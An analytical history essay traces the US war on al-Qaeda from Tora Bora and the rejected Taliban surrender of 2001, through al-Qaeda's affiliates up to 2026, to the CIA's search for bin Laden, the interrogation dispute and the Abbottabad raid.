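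Franks told Crumpton that assembling a large enough force would take weeks and that bin Laden might vanish by then. Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, feared that a large American presence would set off an insurgency, and the special operations commander in Afghanistan did not want to alienate his Afghan allies. Franks's deputy, Michael DeLong, later told the committee's staff that the military lacked the necessary helicopters and medical support. He also said that Washington did not want American troops in battle before Hamid Karzai, the Pashtun leader it favoured to head an interim government, had taken office. Franks also had another task, because on 21 November Bush had asked for an updated plan for war with Iraq.

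There is strong evidence that bin Laden was at Tora Bora. A CIA specialist who had studied his voice for seven years recognised it on a radio the Americans had taken from a dead fighter. The official history of US Special Operations Command places him there on several days between 9 and 14 December, and bin Laden himself described the bombardment in a 2003 recording. Franks's public defence was that nobody knew whether bin Laden was there, and in 2004 he wrote that some intelligence had placed bin Laden in Pakistan or Kashmir. DeLong had written in his memoir that bin Laden was "definitely there" at Tora Bora, but he withdrew the statement that autumn, when the battle had become an issue in the presidential election.

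The practical objections to sending more troops are stronger. O'Hanlon estimated that closing the 100 to 150 routes nearest Tora Bora would have taken 1,000 to 3,000 troops, and that flying them in would have taken a week or more. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democratic majority staff concluded that enough soldiers were in or near Afghanistan and that the operation was risky but feasible. Helicopters carried troops over 11,000-foot mountains a few months later. Yet Fury, who wanted to attack, thought bin Laden would have left sooner if he had heard that Americans were surrounding him. More troops would have improved the odds of catching him, perhaps greatly, but only if they had arrived quickly and without warning.

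### Operation Anaconda and the position in mid-2002

The last large battle took place in March 2002 in the Shahi Kot valley, also in eastern Afghanistan. Hastert writes in *Operation Anaconda* that American commanders wanted to avoid another Tora Bora, so they planned to surround the enemy quickly with American and Afghan troops. About 1,500 Western soldiers and 2,000 Afghans took part, against an estimated 1,000 fighters. Poor intelligence turned the plan into a long, slow fight in which eight Americans died. *The Coils of the Anaconda* concludes that the battle shattered the enemy as a conventional force.

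By the middle of 2002 al-Qaeda had lost its camps, its weapons stores and the protection of the Taliban government. The United States had lost few lives in the invasion and spent relatively little. About 30 Americans had died by mid-March, more than half of them in accidents, and the war had cost $3.8 billion by early January. Many more Afghans died. O'Hanlon cites a tally of 8,000 to 12,000 Taliban dead and about 1,000 civilians.

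Al-Qaeda's losses are less certain. *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (Cohen, Preble and Toft, 2023) cites an Army history's estimate that 600 to 800 of al-Qaeda's original 2,000 to 3,000 fighters died. That would leave between 1,200 and 2,400 alive, some of them in prison. Counts of prisoners often combine al-Qaeda with the Taliban, so they do not show how many al-Qaeda members the coalition had captured. An air strike in November had apparently killed Atef, the group's military chief.

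Bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, escaped. Al-Qaeda's leaders gathered their forces in North Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas, while the Taliban's leaders regrouped near the Pakistani city of Quetta. A smaller party of al-Qaeda members, including the Egyptian commander Saif al-Adel and some of bin Laden's relatives, went to Iran. The invasion had closed the Afghan haven in about two months, but many of the people who had used it were now in countries where American troops could not follow.

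### The surrender offer of December 2001

The Taliban's defeat also gave the United States a chance to separate them from al-Qaeda. On 5 December Afghan delegates meeting in Bonn, Germany, agreed on an interim government under Karzai. The same day a Taliban delegation led by the defence minister, Mullah Obaidullah, and Omar's aide Tayeb Agha met Karzai in southern Afghanistan. They agreed to give up their weapons and not to resist the new government. Karzai announced that the Taliban would surrender Kandahar and the provinces of Helmand and Zabul, and that ordinary fighters could go home under an amnesty. He insisted that foreign terrorists be expelled and tried, and said Omar would be safe only if he denounced terrorism.

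The two sides described the terms differently. The Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan said the Taliban would hand their weapons to tribal elders, not to Karzai, and that Omar would live in Kandahar under a local leader's protection, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Taliban agree to surrender their last bastion*. Tayeb Agha later said the Taliban had also asked to choose the governors of three provinces. Barnett Rubin, who worked with the UN's political team, remembered only a demand for amnesty, as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Did the war in Afghanistan have to happen?*.

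American officials objected to any leniency for Omar. On 6 December Rumsfeld rejected an arrangement that would let him "live in dignity" in Afghanistan, and hinted that Washington would drop Afghan allies who frustrated its goals. According to Dawn's *Coalition rules out amnesty for Omar* (2001), a coalition spokesman also ruled out amnesty for other senior Taliban. The next day Gul Agha Sherzai, a rival warlord, ignored Karzai's request to stand down and seized Kandahar. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that the Pentagon had arranged this. By 8 December Karzai was saying that Omar must stand trial. Two writers say Karzai told them that Rumsfeld had phoned to demand the reversal, but in 2021 Karzai denied that the Americans had pressured him.

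Further approaches followed, including a proposal in early 2002 by the former Taliban foreign minister, Wakil Ahmed Mutawakil, for a party of ex-Taliban that would support Karzai. Vice President Dick Cheney turned the idea down, and the Americans held Mutawakil at Bagram air base until late 2003. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the United States wasted a real chance of peace because its officials treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda as one enemy. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time, gave those officials another reason to be harsh, arguing that overthrowing the Taliban would warn other governments against sheltering terrorists.

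Brooking, a former British diplomat who attended the Bonn conference, agrees that Washington missed an opportunity but is more cautious about how big it was. It is unclear who authorised the December offer, and the Taliban made it when they were losing and trying to save what they could. By one account, Omar wanted to fight a guerrilla war and gave way only because his commanders refused to fight one. Nobody seems to have suggested inviting the Taliban to Bonn, though the UN envoy who ran the conference later called their absence "the original sin".

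The United States could therefore have accepted a surrender, but it opposed the terms that would have protected the Taliban's leaders. It is much less certain that a surrender would have brought lasting peace, which also depended on Pakistan and on warlords like Sherzai. But trying it would have carried little risk, because the Taliban had already lost the cities and American aircraft could have resumed bombing if the Taliban broke the agreement. Instead, American forces and their Afghan allies kept hunting former Taliban, sometimes acting on accusations from local enemies who collected a bounty. Many fled to Pakistan to avoid arrest, and the movement rebuilt itself there for the insurgency that followed.

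## How al-Qaeda survived the loss of its base

The invasion scattered al-Qaeda's leaders across Pakistan and Iran and left the group with no place to train and screen thousands of volunteers. Iran was a poor substitute for the Afghan base. In a 19-page account kept among bin Laden's papers, a senior jihadist wrote that Iran had offered some Saudi members money, weapons and training in Hezbollah's camps in Lebanon in exchange for attacks on American interests in Saudi Arabia and the Gulf. Al-Qaeda's men broke the terms of their stay, and Iran detained some of them. Bin Laden still called Iran the group's "main artery" for money, people and messages, according to Long War Journal's *CIA releases massive trove of Osama bin Laden's files* (2017).

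Al-Qaeda survived as a small core in hiding and a growing number of affiliates elsewhere. Analysts disagree about how much the core could still do, and both sides draw on the papers that American commandos took from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in May 2011.

### The Abbottabad papers

The United States released the papers slowly. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published the first 17 documents in May 2012. They totalled 175 pages in Arabic and dated from September 2006 to April 2011, according to Small Wars Journal's *Letters from Abbottabad* (2012). Brookings' *The Al Qaeda Document Release* warned readers to keep their judgements tentative, because the commandos had taken perhaps 6,000 documents. *Bin Laden's Bookshelf*, a website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists further releases of 103, 113 and 49 items between May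 2015 and January 2017. In November 2017 the CIA released about 470,000 digital files, including audio, images and video, and withheld an unspecified number.

Nelly Lahoud, a scholar of jihadist groups, has made the fullest case that al-Qaeda's core was broken. *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (Lahoud 2021) relies mainly on the files released in 2017. She and two assistants went through 96,000 of them, and she spent three years analysing nearly 6,000 pages of al-Qaeda's internal messages from 2000 to 2011. She told War Room, a US Army War College publication, that the letters show a group short of money and unable to move about. In her reading, the fall of the Taliban "shattered" al-Qaeda and stopped it from mounting international attacks.

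In papers from his last months, bin Laden complained that his "brothers" had become a "liability" because their attacks killed civilians and repelled Muslims. When crowds overthrew the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, he worried that al-Qaeda was playing no part and told his family that they could only pray harder. His one public statement on the uprisings went through at least 16 drafts, and he died before making the final recording.

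Lahoud's book on the Bin Laden papers contends that the West overestimated al-Qaeda in the decade after September 11, according to *A New Look at al-Qaeda through the Bin Laden Papers* (Schweitzer, 2022). Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine critical of American military intervention, went further, using the book to support the view that the United States had spent trillions of dollars fighting an enemy that "scarcely existed". But Lahoud dates al-Qaeda's collapse to the fall of the Taliban. If she is right, the invasion badly damaged the core, and al-Qaeda's weakness afterwards does not prove that it was weak before.

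The Long War Journal, part of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, worked from an advance copy of many of the 2017 files and reached a different conclusion. Its analysts found that bin Laden ran a global network through committees and lieutenants until he died. Affiliates in Yemen, North Africa and Somalia regularly asked for his direction and received it. Al-Qaeda also moved people back into Afghanistan in 2010 to fight beside the Taliban. Smith (2015), in *Abbottabad Documents Revealed in US v. Abid Naseer*, made a similar argument using papers from Naseer's trial in New York, where prosecutors had presented them. The jury convicted Naseer, a Pakistani, over a 2009 al-Qaeda plot to bomb a shopping centre in Manchester.

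That plot is hard to reconcile with a complete halt to attacks abroad, although British police arrested the suspects before they could carry it out. The evidence that bin Laden was in command also has weaknesses. A letter asking for his guidance shows that an affiliate respected him, but not that it obeyed his answer or that he could supply men or money. His house was also more likely to contain letters from loyal subordinates than traces of the people who ignored him. The Long War Journal published its findings as preliminary observations on the day of the release. It described a 228-page notebook as bin Laden's own journal, but Bergen (2021), one of his biographers, says two of bin Laden's daughters kept it, and Lahoud describes it as a record of family conversations.

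Both sides accept that al-Qaeda never carried out another attack on the scale of September 11, although bin Laden wanted to. The papers suggest that al-Qaeda's core could still advise other groups and attempt smaller plots, but could no longer spend several years preparing a large operation as it had in Kandahar.

### How affiliation works

A group becomes an affiliate when its leader swears *bay'a*, a religious oath of obedience, to al-Qaeda's leader and al-Qaeda's leader accepts it. The oath binds one person to another, so a new leader is expected to renew it. Either side may want to keep the oath secret. Bin Laden sometimes told followers to hide their allegiance because he thought publicity would cause them more trouble. Al-Shabaab in Somalia announced its merger with al-Qaeda only in February 2012, nine months after bin Laden's death.

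The affiliate gains a famous name, which helps it attract donors and foreign recruits, and may also get advice and trainers. In return, it is more likely to be targeted by the United States. The core gains a presence in wars it did not start and fighters it does not have to pay. Barak Mendelsohn, a political scientist, argues in *The al-Qaeda Franchise* (2016) that al-Qaeda took on branches to stay relevant when it was struggling to carry out its own attacks, and that the branches then weakened its control and damaged its reputation.

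In early 2011 the researcher Leah Farrall called al-Qaeda a "devolved network hierarchy", meaning that the core did not fully command its branches but did more than inspire them (quoted in the blog Gunpowder & Lead, 2012). Slow communications reduced the core's control further. Bin Laden had no telephone or internet connection and relied on couriers, so he often learned of events on distant battlefields long after they had happened. Affiliates that could tax territory or collect ransoms also did not need the core's money.

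### Where the affiliates came from

The main affiliates outside South Asia joined over more than a decade.

| Region | Affiliate | Origin | Joined al-Qaeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Al-Qaeda in Iraq | Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's network of foreign and Iraqi fighters | October 2004 |
| North Africa | Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM) | An Algerian insurgent group | September 2006 |
| Yemen and Saudi Arabia | Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP) | Al-Qaeda's own Saudi and Yemeni branches | January 2009, when the branches merged |
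| Somalia | Al-Shabaab | A militia of the Islamic courts that controlled Mogadishu in 2006 | February 2012, publicly |
| Syria | Al-Nusra Front | Members of the Iraqi branch who crossed the border in 2011 | April 2013; left in July 2016 |
| Sahel | Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) | AQIM's Saharan wing and three Malian groups | March 2017 |
| Syria | Hurras al-Din | Al-Nusra members who stayed loyal to al-Qaeda | February 2018 |

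The loss of Afghanistan contributed most directly to the rise of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). Saudis who had trained in the Afghan camps went home and began a bombing campaign in 2003. When the Saudi police crushed it, survivors crossed into Yemen. The Yemeni branch's leader, Nasir al-Wuhayshi, had been bin Laden's secretary in Afghanistan. He fled to Iran after the invasion, Iran handed him over to Yemen, and he escaped from a prison in Sanaa in 2006. AQAP went on to attempt attacks on American aircraft, so the invasion had partly moved the danger from Afghanistan to Yemen. But the group's later growth owed more to the collapse of the Yemeni state. AQAP seized towns in the 2011 uprising and held the port of Mukalla for a year from April 2015, during a civil war.

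The North African and Somali groups grew mainly out of local conflicts. AQIM's parent group split from another group during Algeria's civil war and had been fighting the government since 1998. By 2006 it was losing, and the al-Qaeda name offered it a new purpose. A few of al-Shabaab's founders had trained in Afghanistan, but the group became a mass movement by resisting the Ethiopian army, which invaded Somalia in December 2006. Algeria and Somalia would probably have had jihadist insurgencies even if al-Qaeda had kept its Afghan camps.

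The Arab uprisings led to two more wars, in Mali and Syria. After the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, weapons and Tuareg fighters moved south into Mali, where the fighters started a rebellion that AQIM and its allies soon took over. These groups held the north of the country until French troops drove them out of the towns in early 2013. In Syria, the government's violent response to protests led to a civil war that drew in thousands of foreigners. Al-Qaeda had not foreseen the uprisings, as the Long War Journal notes, but it moved quickly into countries such as Libya once the old governments fell.

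The American invasion of 2003 was the main cause of al-Qaeda's growth in Iraq. The loss of Afghanistan contributed only by leading Zarqawi there. He was a Jordanian who had run a training camp near Herat, in western Afghanistan, and fled in late 2001. According to an audio biography among the Abbottabad files, he was in Baghdad before the Americans arrived. His network became powerful because the occupation gave it foreign troops to fight, a disbanded army to recruit from and a Sunni minority that had just lost power. The same administration ordered both invasions, but invading Iraq was a separate choice, and its consequences do not count among the harms of closing the Afghan camps.

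### The Iraqi affiliate and the Islamic State

Zarqawi's oath in October 2004 gave al-Qaeda a leading part in the war that jihadists cared about most, but it also tied the group's name to a man whose strategy its leaders disliked. Zarqawi wanted a civil war between Sunnis and Shias, and his men bombed mosques, markets and pilgrims to provoke one. Zawahiri wrote to him in 2005 to ask whether ordinary Muslims would ever accept such killing, but the attacks continued.

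In November 2005 Zarqawi's bombers struck three hotels in Amman, Jordan, and killed about 60 people. The attack damaged bin Laden's standing in the country, though he may have had no part in it. Before the bombing, 61 per cent of Jordanians had told the pollster Pew that he was a positive force in world affairs. The following year 24 per cent said so, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One year after Osama bin Laden's killing, Al Qaeda is in tatters*.

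An American air strike killed Zarqawi in June 2006. In October his successors declared an "Islamic State of Iraq", apparently without consulting bin Laden. Sunni tribes had meanwhile begun to fight the group with American money and support, and by 2010 it had lost most of its territory and many of its leaders. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then little known, took command that year and began a wave of attacks on Christians and Shias. Lahoud recounts that a few months before the Abbottabad raid, Zawahiri asked bin Laden in a letter whether the Iraqis were "not content with the number of their current enemies". He wanted bin Laden to order an end to the attacks. *Bin Laden Letters Show Desire to Attack U.S. Targets* (Pellerin, 2012) reports that in the first of the West Point documents, bin Laden similarly urged jihadist groups to stop domestic attacks that killed Muslim civilians and to concentrate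 on the United States.

The final quarrel was about Syria. In 2011 Baghdadi sent a small party across the border under Abu Mohammed al-Jolani, a Syrian who had fought in Iraq. Jolani's group, the al-Nusra Front, did so well that in April 2013 Baghdadi announced that he was absorbing it into an Islamic State of Iraq and Syria. Jolani refused and swore allegiance directly to Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor. Zawahiri ruled that the two groups should stay separate and that Baghdadi should confine himself to Iraq. Baghdadi ignored the ruling, and in February 2014 al-Qaeda disowned him.

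Being expelled from al-Qaeda did Baghdadi little harm. In June 2014 his forces took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and he declared himself caliph, the ruler of all Muslims. By claiming that title, he was also demanding that al-Qaeda's affiliates abandon Zawahiri. The large affiliates refused, but factions and individual commanders defected in several countries, and former members of the TTP founded ISIS-K in early 2015. For several years the Islamic State attracted far more foreign recruits than al-Qaeda did. It lost the last village it held in Syria in 2019.

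Jolani also broke with al-Qaeda, in July 2016. He formed a new group called Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham and fought the al-Qaeda loyalists who had rejected the split. His forces overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, but their victory did not give al-Qaeda a new host. Under his real name, Ahmed al-Sharaa, he is now Syria's interim president, and his government joined the international coalition against the Islamic State in November 2025. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on him that month, and a sanctions committee removed his group from its list in February 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026).

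### The affiliates in 2026

About two-thirds of the fighters in the al-Qaeda and Islamic State networks are now in Africa, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), which summarizes the team's August findings. JNIM has 7,000 to 8,000 fighters, about half of them in Mali. Its total strength is more than twice that of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before the invasion, though its members are mostly fighting their own governments.

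JNIM's most effective recent tactic has been a fuel blockade. In August 2025 it moved fighters to the highways that connect Mali with Senegal, Mauritania, Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire. From September they attacked convoys bound for the capital, Bamako, and destroyed hundreds of tankers, according to the *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). Member states judged that JNIM could not occupy the city and was trying to force the government to negotiate. In October JNIM carried out its first attack in Nigeria, killing one soldier, and advertised the attack as proof of expansion.

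On 25 April 2026, JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked Bamako and several other towns at once. A suicide bomber killed Mali's defence minister, General Sadio Camara, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The alliance is practical. The analyst Heni Nsaibia explained in the Associated Press's *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) that both groups want to defeat the Malian army and its Russian partners.

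A kidnapping helped pay for this offensive. In September 2025 JNIM seized a member of the United Arab Emirates' royal family near Bamako and released him for about $50 million. Ransoms for foreigners usually range from $4 million to $6 million, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), carrying a Reuters report on the UN Monitoring Team's findings. The $50 million exceeded the CIA's estimate of al-Qaeda's yearly budget before 2001. Most of the ransom went to JNIM's units in the Sahel. AQIM received a share and passed some of it to AQAP and to al-Qaeda's core, which is probably in Iran or Afghanistan. The Monitoring Team does not explain how it traced the money, and Reuters could not confirm how much each group received.

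Other affiliates vary widely in strength. AQIM itself has only about 200 fighters in North Africa and has moved most of its activity to northern Mali. Hurras al-Din announced its dissolution in January 2025, but the Monitoring Team regards this as superficial and says the group still has up to 1,000 fighters in Syria, half of them foreigners. Al-Shabaab, the richest affiliate, slowed its advance on Mogadishu in July 2025 and concentrated on central Somalia, while African Union and Somali forces recaptured some key towns near the capital. A later UN assessment found that the group was changing its methods more than retreating, according to WardheerNews' *UN Report Warns Al-Shabaab Is Adapting Rather Than Retreating* (2026).

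AQAP has an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 fighters, mostly in remote parts of southern and eastern Yemen. It carried out at least 14 attacks in two Yemeni provinces between June and October 2025, some with armed drones. Its leadership council has reportedly discussed carrying out attacks abroad and creating a maritime unit. The Monitoring Team therefore considers the external threat from AQAP to be growing, although opportunistic. ACLED's *Al-Qaeda's "new normal" in Yemen* (2026) gives a less alarming assessment. It finds that Saad al-Awlaki, the group's leader since 2024, has spoken of changing its focus but has largely continued a low-level war against southern Yemeni forces, while dealing pragmatically with the Houthi movement that controls the north-west.

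Al-Qaeda's core leadership has become hard to assess. In February the Monitoring Team described it as cohesive but isolated, and reported discontent with Saif al-Adel, the de facto leader since an American drone strike killed Zawahiri in 2022. Awlaki has reduced mentions of the core in AQAP's propaganda and increasingly acts like the network's leader. By August the Monitoring Team called the core leadership marginalised and its capacity for external operations unclear, according to a summary in Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026).

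Bill Roggio, the Long War Journal's editor, and Edmund Fitton-Brown, a former head of the Monitoring Team, reject that judgement in FDD's *UN report* (2026) and point to the ransom as a source of new strength. The payment is good evidence that at least one affiliate still feels an obligation to the core, but weaker evidence that the core commands it. JNIM carried out the kidnapping for its own war, and most of the money stayed in the Sahel. Even a small sum could matter, however, since the September 11 plot cost no more than one per cent of what JNIM received.

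## The ten-year search for Osama bin Laden

Bin Laden evaded capture for more than nine years after he slipped out of Tora Bora. He spent most of that time in Pakistan, including six years in one compound in Abbottabad, a garrison town 35 miles north of Islamabad, according to ABC News' *Leaked Osama Bin Laden Report Accuses Pakistani Officials of 'Gross Incompetence'* (2013). The compound was less than a mile from a Pakistani military academy.

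### How he stayed hidden

Bin Laden survived by giving up most of what al-Qaeda had enjoyed in Afghanistan. He stayed indoors, avoided meeting other members of the group and kept only a few people around him. Couriers carried his messages because American agencies might have traced a telephone or an internet connection. Even his senior commanders did not know where he lived, according to the Associated Press (2011), so they could not reveal the address if captured.

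The Americans also had the wrong idea of what his hideout would look like. In June 2010 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said on television that bin Laden was in the tribal areas under tremendous security. Kompas (2011) reported that American officials had known about the Abbottabad house for years, but they expected him to have heavily armed guards, and nobody patrolled this house. Abbottabad was a fairly wealthy town with many retired soldiers, and it had escaped the terrorist attacks that hit other parts of Pakistan.

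In January 2004, the CIA heard an accurate description of how bin Laden was living. Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative captured in Iraqi Kurdistan, guessed that bin Laden was living with a family in a house somewhere in Pakistan, with one or two guards. Ghul thought the most likely area was around Peshawar, a city near the Afghan border.

Bin Laden's safety depended on two brothers who sheltered him for eight years, one of them the courier known as Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. By January 2011 the brothers were exhausted and had quarrelled openly with him, according to the CIA's *Minutes and Years*. He agreed in writing to let them hand the job to others and planned to move by September, but the Americans already watching the house did not know this.

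### The trail to the courier

By January 2002, American agencies were monitoring a phone number linked to al-Kuwaiti, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 summary of its study of CIA detention. By April they knew that someone using it had been in contact with bin Laden's family. That summer two prisoners held by other governments linked al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden, and one said that al-Kuwaiti often travelled to meet him. But al-Kuwaiti stopped using the phone and his email account that year, and the CIA did not know his real name.

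Al-Kuwaiti became a more promising target in 2004, when Ghul called him bin Laden's "closest assistant" and one of three people likely to be with bin Laden. Two higher-ranking prisoners contradicted Ghul. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed played down al-Kuwaiti's importance, and Abu Faraj al-Libi, once al-Qaeda's third-ranking leader, denied knowing him. By May 2007 CIA officers had concluded that both men were probably lying to protect bin Laden, which made al-Kuwaiti look more important.

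Later that year analysts went back to the 2002 debriefings of a prisoner in foreign custody and found a lead to al-Kuwaiti's identity. The partial name they were using turned out to be that of the courier's dead brother, but it helped them map the family and find the courier's own name.

In 2009 American agencies compared the voice of a man on a phone in Pakistan with recordings from a number al-Kuwaiti had stopped using seven years earlier, and judged that the man was probably the courier. They knew roughly where he and his brother operated, but not where they lived. In 2010 an intercepted call he made away from home led them to him in Peshawar. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* says he drove a white jeep with a picture of a rhinoceros on its spare tyre. They followed the jeep, and in August it led them to the compound in Abbottabad.

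The compound was about eight times the size of other homes in the area, with outer walls 12 to 18 feet high, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*. A seven-foot wall screened a third-floor terrace. The residents burned their rubbish, while their neighbours put it out for collection. The property was worth about $1 million but had no phone or internet line, and the brothers had no obvious source of wealth. A third family lived there, and its size and make-up matched those of the family analysts expected to find with bin Laden.

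The CIA set up a safe house in the town and used Pakistani informants to study the residents' routines. In December 2010 it had to ask Congress for tens of millions of dollars to pay for this work, according to The Daily Beast's *CIA Had Safe House in Bin Laden's Town* (2011). But the evidence remained circumstantial. High walls and burned rubbish suggested that someone was hiding there but did not prove who.

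### The dispute over coercive interrogation

Three days after the raid that killed bin Laden, Panetta told senators that "clearly the tipoff on the couriers came from those interviews", meaning the CIA's interviews of prisoners. The agency had used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on many of these prisoners, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared such statements with the CIA's records and found the statements inaccurate.

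No CIA prisoner gave information about al-Kuwaiti in 2002, when the agency was already tracking his phone and email. Ghul gave the most accurate account of al-Kuwaiti of any CIA prisoner, and he gave it before interrogators coerced him. One officer recalled that he "opened up right away". The committee found that he added nothing of substance about al-Kuwaiti after the coercion began. Interrogators waterboarded Mohammed at least 183 times, and he still maintained afterward that al-Kuwaiti was not a courier.

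The committee also checked a chart that the CIA had sent it to support Panetta's testimony. The chart listed twelve prisoners who had linked al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden, and showed that the agency had coerced nine of them. Five of the nine had talked about al-Kuwaiti before the coercion began. Three others gave information that the CIA judged fabricated. The ninth, Abu Zubaydah, offered only speculation, three years after interrogators had waterboarded him.

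In its June 2013 reply, the CIA argued that the early reports did not distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many other men who had known bin Laden before Tora Bora. It gave more weight to Ammar al-Baluchi, Mohammed's nephew, who, after coercion, was the first prisoner to reveal that al-Kuwaiti was carrying bin Laden's messages after that battle. The agency also said that Ghul became more specific after coercion, describing a letter that al-Kuwaiti had delivered from bin Laden to Abu Faraj in late 2003. It added that al-Kuwaiti's old phone number had never led to any of bin Laden's known hiding places.

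The CIA is probably right that the early reports look more significant in hindsight than they did in 2002. But Baluchi's testimony is weak evidence that coercion worked. In May 2003 he admitted that he had invented information in the previous day's session, in June he mentioned only rumours that al-Kuwaiti was a courier, and in 2004 he withdrew the claim. The old phone number also mattered more than the reply suggests, because the recordings for the voice comparison came from it, as the CIA later acknowledged. Mohammed's and Abu Faraj's lies helped the search by making analysts suspicious, but the two men might have told the same lies without coercion to protect bin Laden.

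The agency conceded that it was "impossible to know in hindsight" whether it could have found bin Laden without coercing prisoners. The records do not show that coercion was necessary, and neither side claims that a coerced prisoner supplied the address.

### A decision on uncertain evidence

President Obama chaired at least five National Security Council meetings on the compound between 14 March and 28 April 2011. His advisers disagreed about whether bin Laden was there. The CIA's lead analyst put the chance at 90 or 95 per cent, its deputy director at 60 per cent and some other analysts at 40 per cent, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), reported that several assessments fell between 60 and 80 per cent. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation".

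Obama complained that the discussion had given him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* treats this as a problem in how analysts report their judgements, and argues that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one clearer estimate. For example, giving equal weight to 40, 60 and 95 per cent produces an estimate of 65 per cent. In a simple model of the decision, attacking is better than doing nothing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that bin Laden is there, *B* is the benefit of killing him and *C* is the harm from attacking the wrong house. At 55 per cent, attacking is better unless the harm from a mistake would be more than about 1.2 times the benefit of success.

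The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts should use statements of confidence to show how far new information might shift an estimate. There was a case for waiting if another month of surveillance could have raised the estimate to 90 per cent or cut it to 20. But if only entering the house could settle the question, delay mainly risked a leak or bin Laden's departure.

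*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's claim that Obama had concluded the odds were about even. On this view, Obama was admitting that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. The disagreement matters less if a president can choose an option that does limited damage when the analysts are wrong, and Obama's options differed greatly in that respect.

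Bombing the compound would have put no American soldiers at risk, but it could have killed everyone inside, including the children, and left no body to identify. The Associated Press reported that the White House rejected the option as too risky, particularly if bin Laden was not there.

A small missile from a drone would have been safer for the neighbours. It would have targeted a man who regularly walked in the courtyard, whom analysts called "the pacer" but could not identify. A miss would have warned bin Laden, and a hit might have left no proof of who had died.

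A joint operation with Pakistan would have avoided violating its sovereignty, but Pakistani officials would have needed to know the target in advance. The United States told no other government about the compound, and the White House said the only reason was the security of the operation and its personnel. American officials had suspected since the 1998 missile strikes that someone in Pakistan might warn bin Laden.

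A raid carried the greatest risk to American troops, who might have had to fight Pakistani forces on the way out. But the troops could identify bin Laden, spare many of the people around him and collect his papers. If he was not there, they could leave having killed far fewer people than a bombing would have.

The odds were little better than in May 1999, when the United States chose not to strike bin Laden in Kandahar. But the September 11 attacks had since made officials much more willing to take risks, and the United States now had bases in Afghanistan, less than two hours from Abbottabad by helicopter. The raid itself was cheap, but it relied on bases the United States had gained by invading and was still fighting a costly war to hold.

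### The raid

A team of Navy SEALs, an American special operations force, trained on a full-size replica of the compound with movable interior walls. Obama ordered the raid on 29 April. Two helicopters reached the house at 12:30 a.m. local time on 2 May, and one crashed without injuring anyone. Nine minutes later the team found bin Laden on the third floor and killed him. They also killed a woman and three men, whom officials believed to be the two brothers and bin Laden's adult son. The team collected many papers and digital files, blew up the damaged helicopter and left after about 40 minutes. Bin Laden's body was buried at sea that day.

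Officials first said that bin Laden had been armed and had used his wife as a shield. The White House soon corrected both claims, according to *White House Corrects Information on bin Laden Raid* (Garamone, 2011). Officials also described a long firefight, but later told American reporters that only a courier had shot at the team, according to the BBC's *LIVE*.

### Complicity or incompetence

Pakistan set up the Abbottabad Commission to investigate how bin Laden had lived there and how the Americans had reached him. The government suppressed the commission's 336-page report until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013. The commission blamed the army, the intelligence services, the police and the civilian administration. According to Al Jazeera's *Bin Laden raid reveals 'state failure'*, it said that "a grave complicity may or may not have been involved" at some level it could not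 determine. But The Century Foundation's *Killing Bin Laden* notes that the commission found no evidence of active connivance to shield him.

Officials could have followed up on many signs. The owners of the house never paid taxes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Abu Faraj had once lived in Abbottabad, and shortly before the raid the authorities arrested an Indonesian militant, Umar Patek, near bin Laden's home. The commission concluded that there had been "no real search". It found that the ISI had stopped tracking bin Laden too early because it thought American interest was fading, Dawn reported.

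Incompetence could plausibly explain Pakistan's failure to find bin Laden, because its security agencies also failed to detect the CIA's operation in Abbottabad and did not react to the raid until it was over. A few officers may still have helped him, and they would have had good reason to leave no record. Even Pakistan's own inquiry could not determine whether the state had lacked the will or the capacity to find him, to use Arsenault and Bacon's terms.

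### The costs in Pakistan

The raid humiliated Pakistan's army, which had neither found bin Laden nor stopped foreign troops from killing him. It was one of several causes of the breach between Pakistan and the United States in 2011. Relations were already poor, partly because a CIA contractor had shot dead two men in Lahore in January. After the raid Pakistan sent many American military trainers home, and in July the United States held back about $800 million in military aid. The worst rupture came in November, when American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. Pakistan then closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months.

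The search also harmed people who had nothing to do with bin Laden. With the help of a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Abbottabad as cover, reportedly to obtain DNA from children in the compound. The campaign evidently did not establish who lived there, since a DNA match would have ended the argument over how likely it was that bin Laden did.

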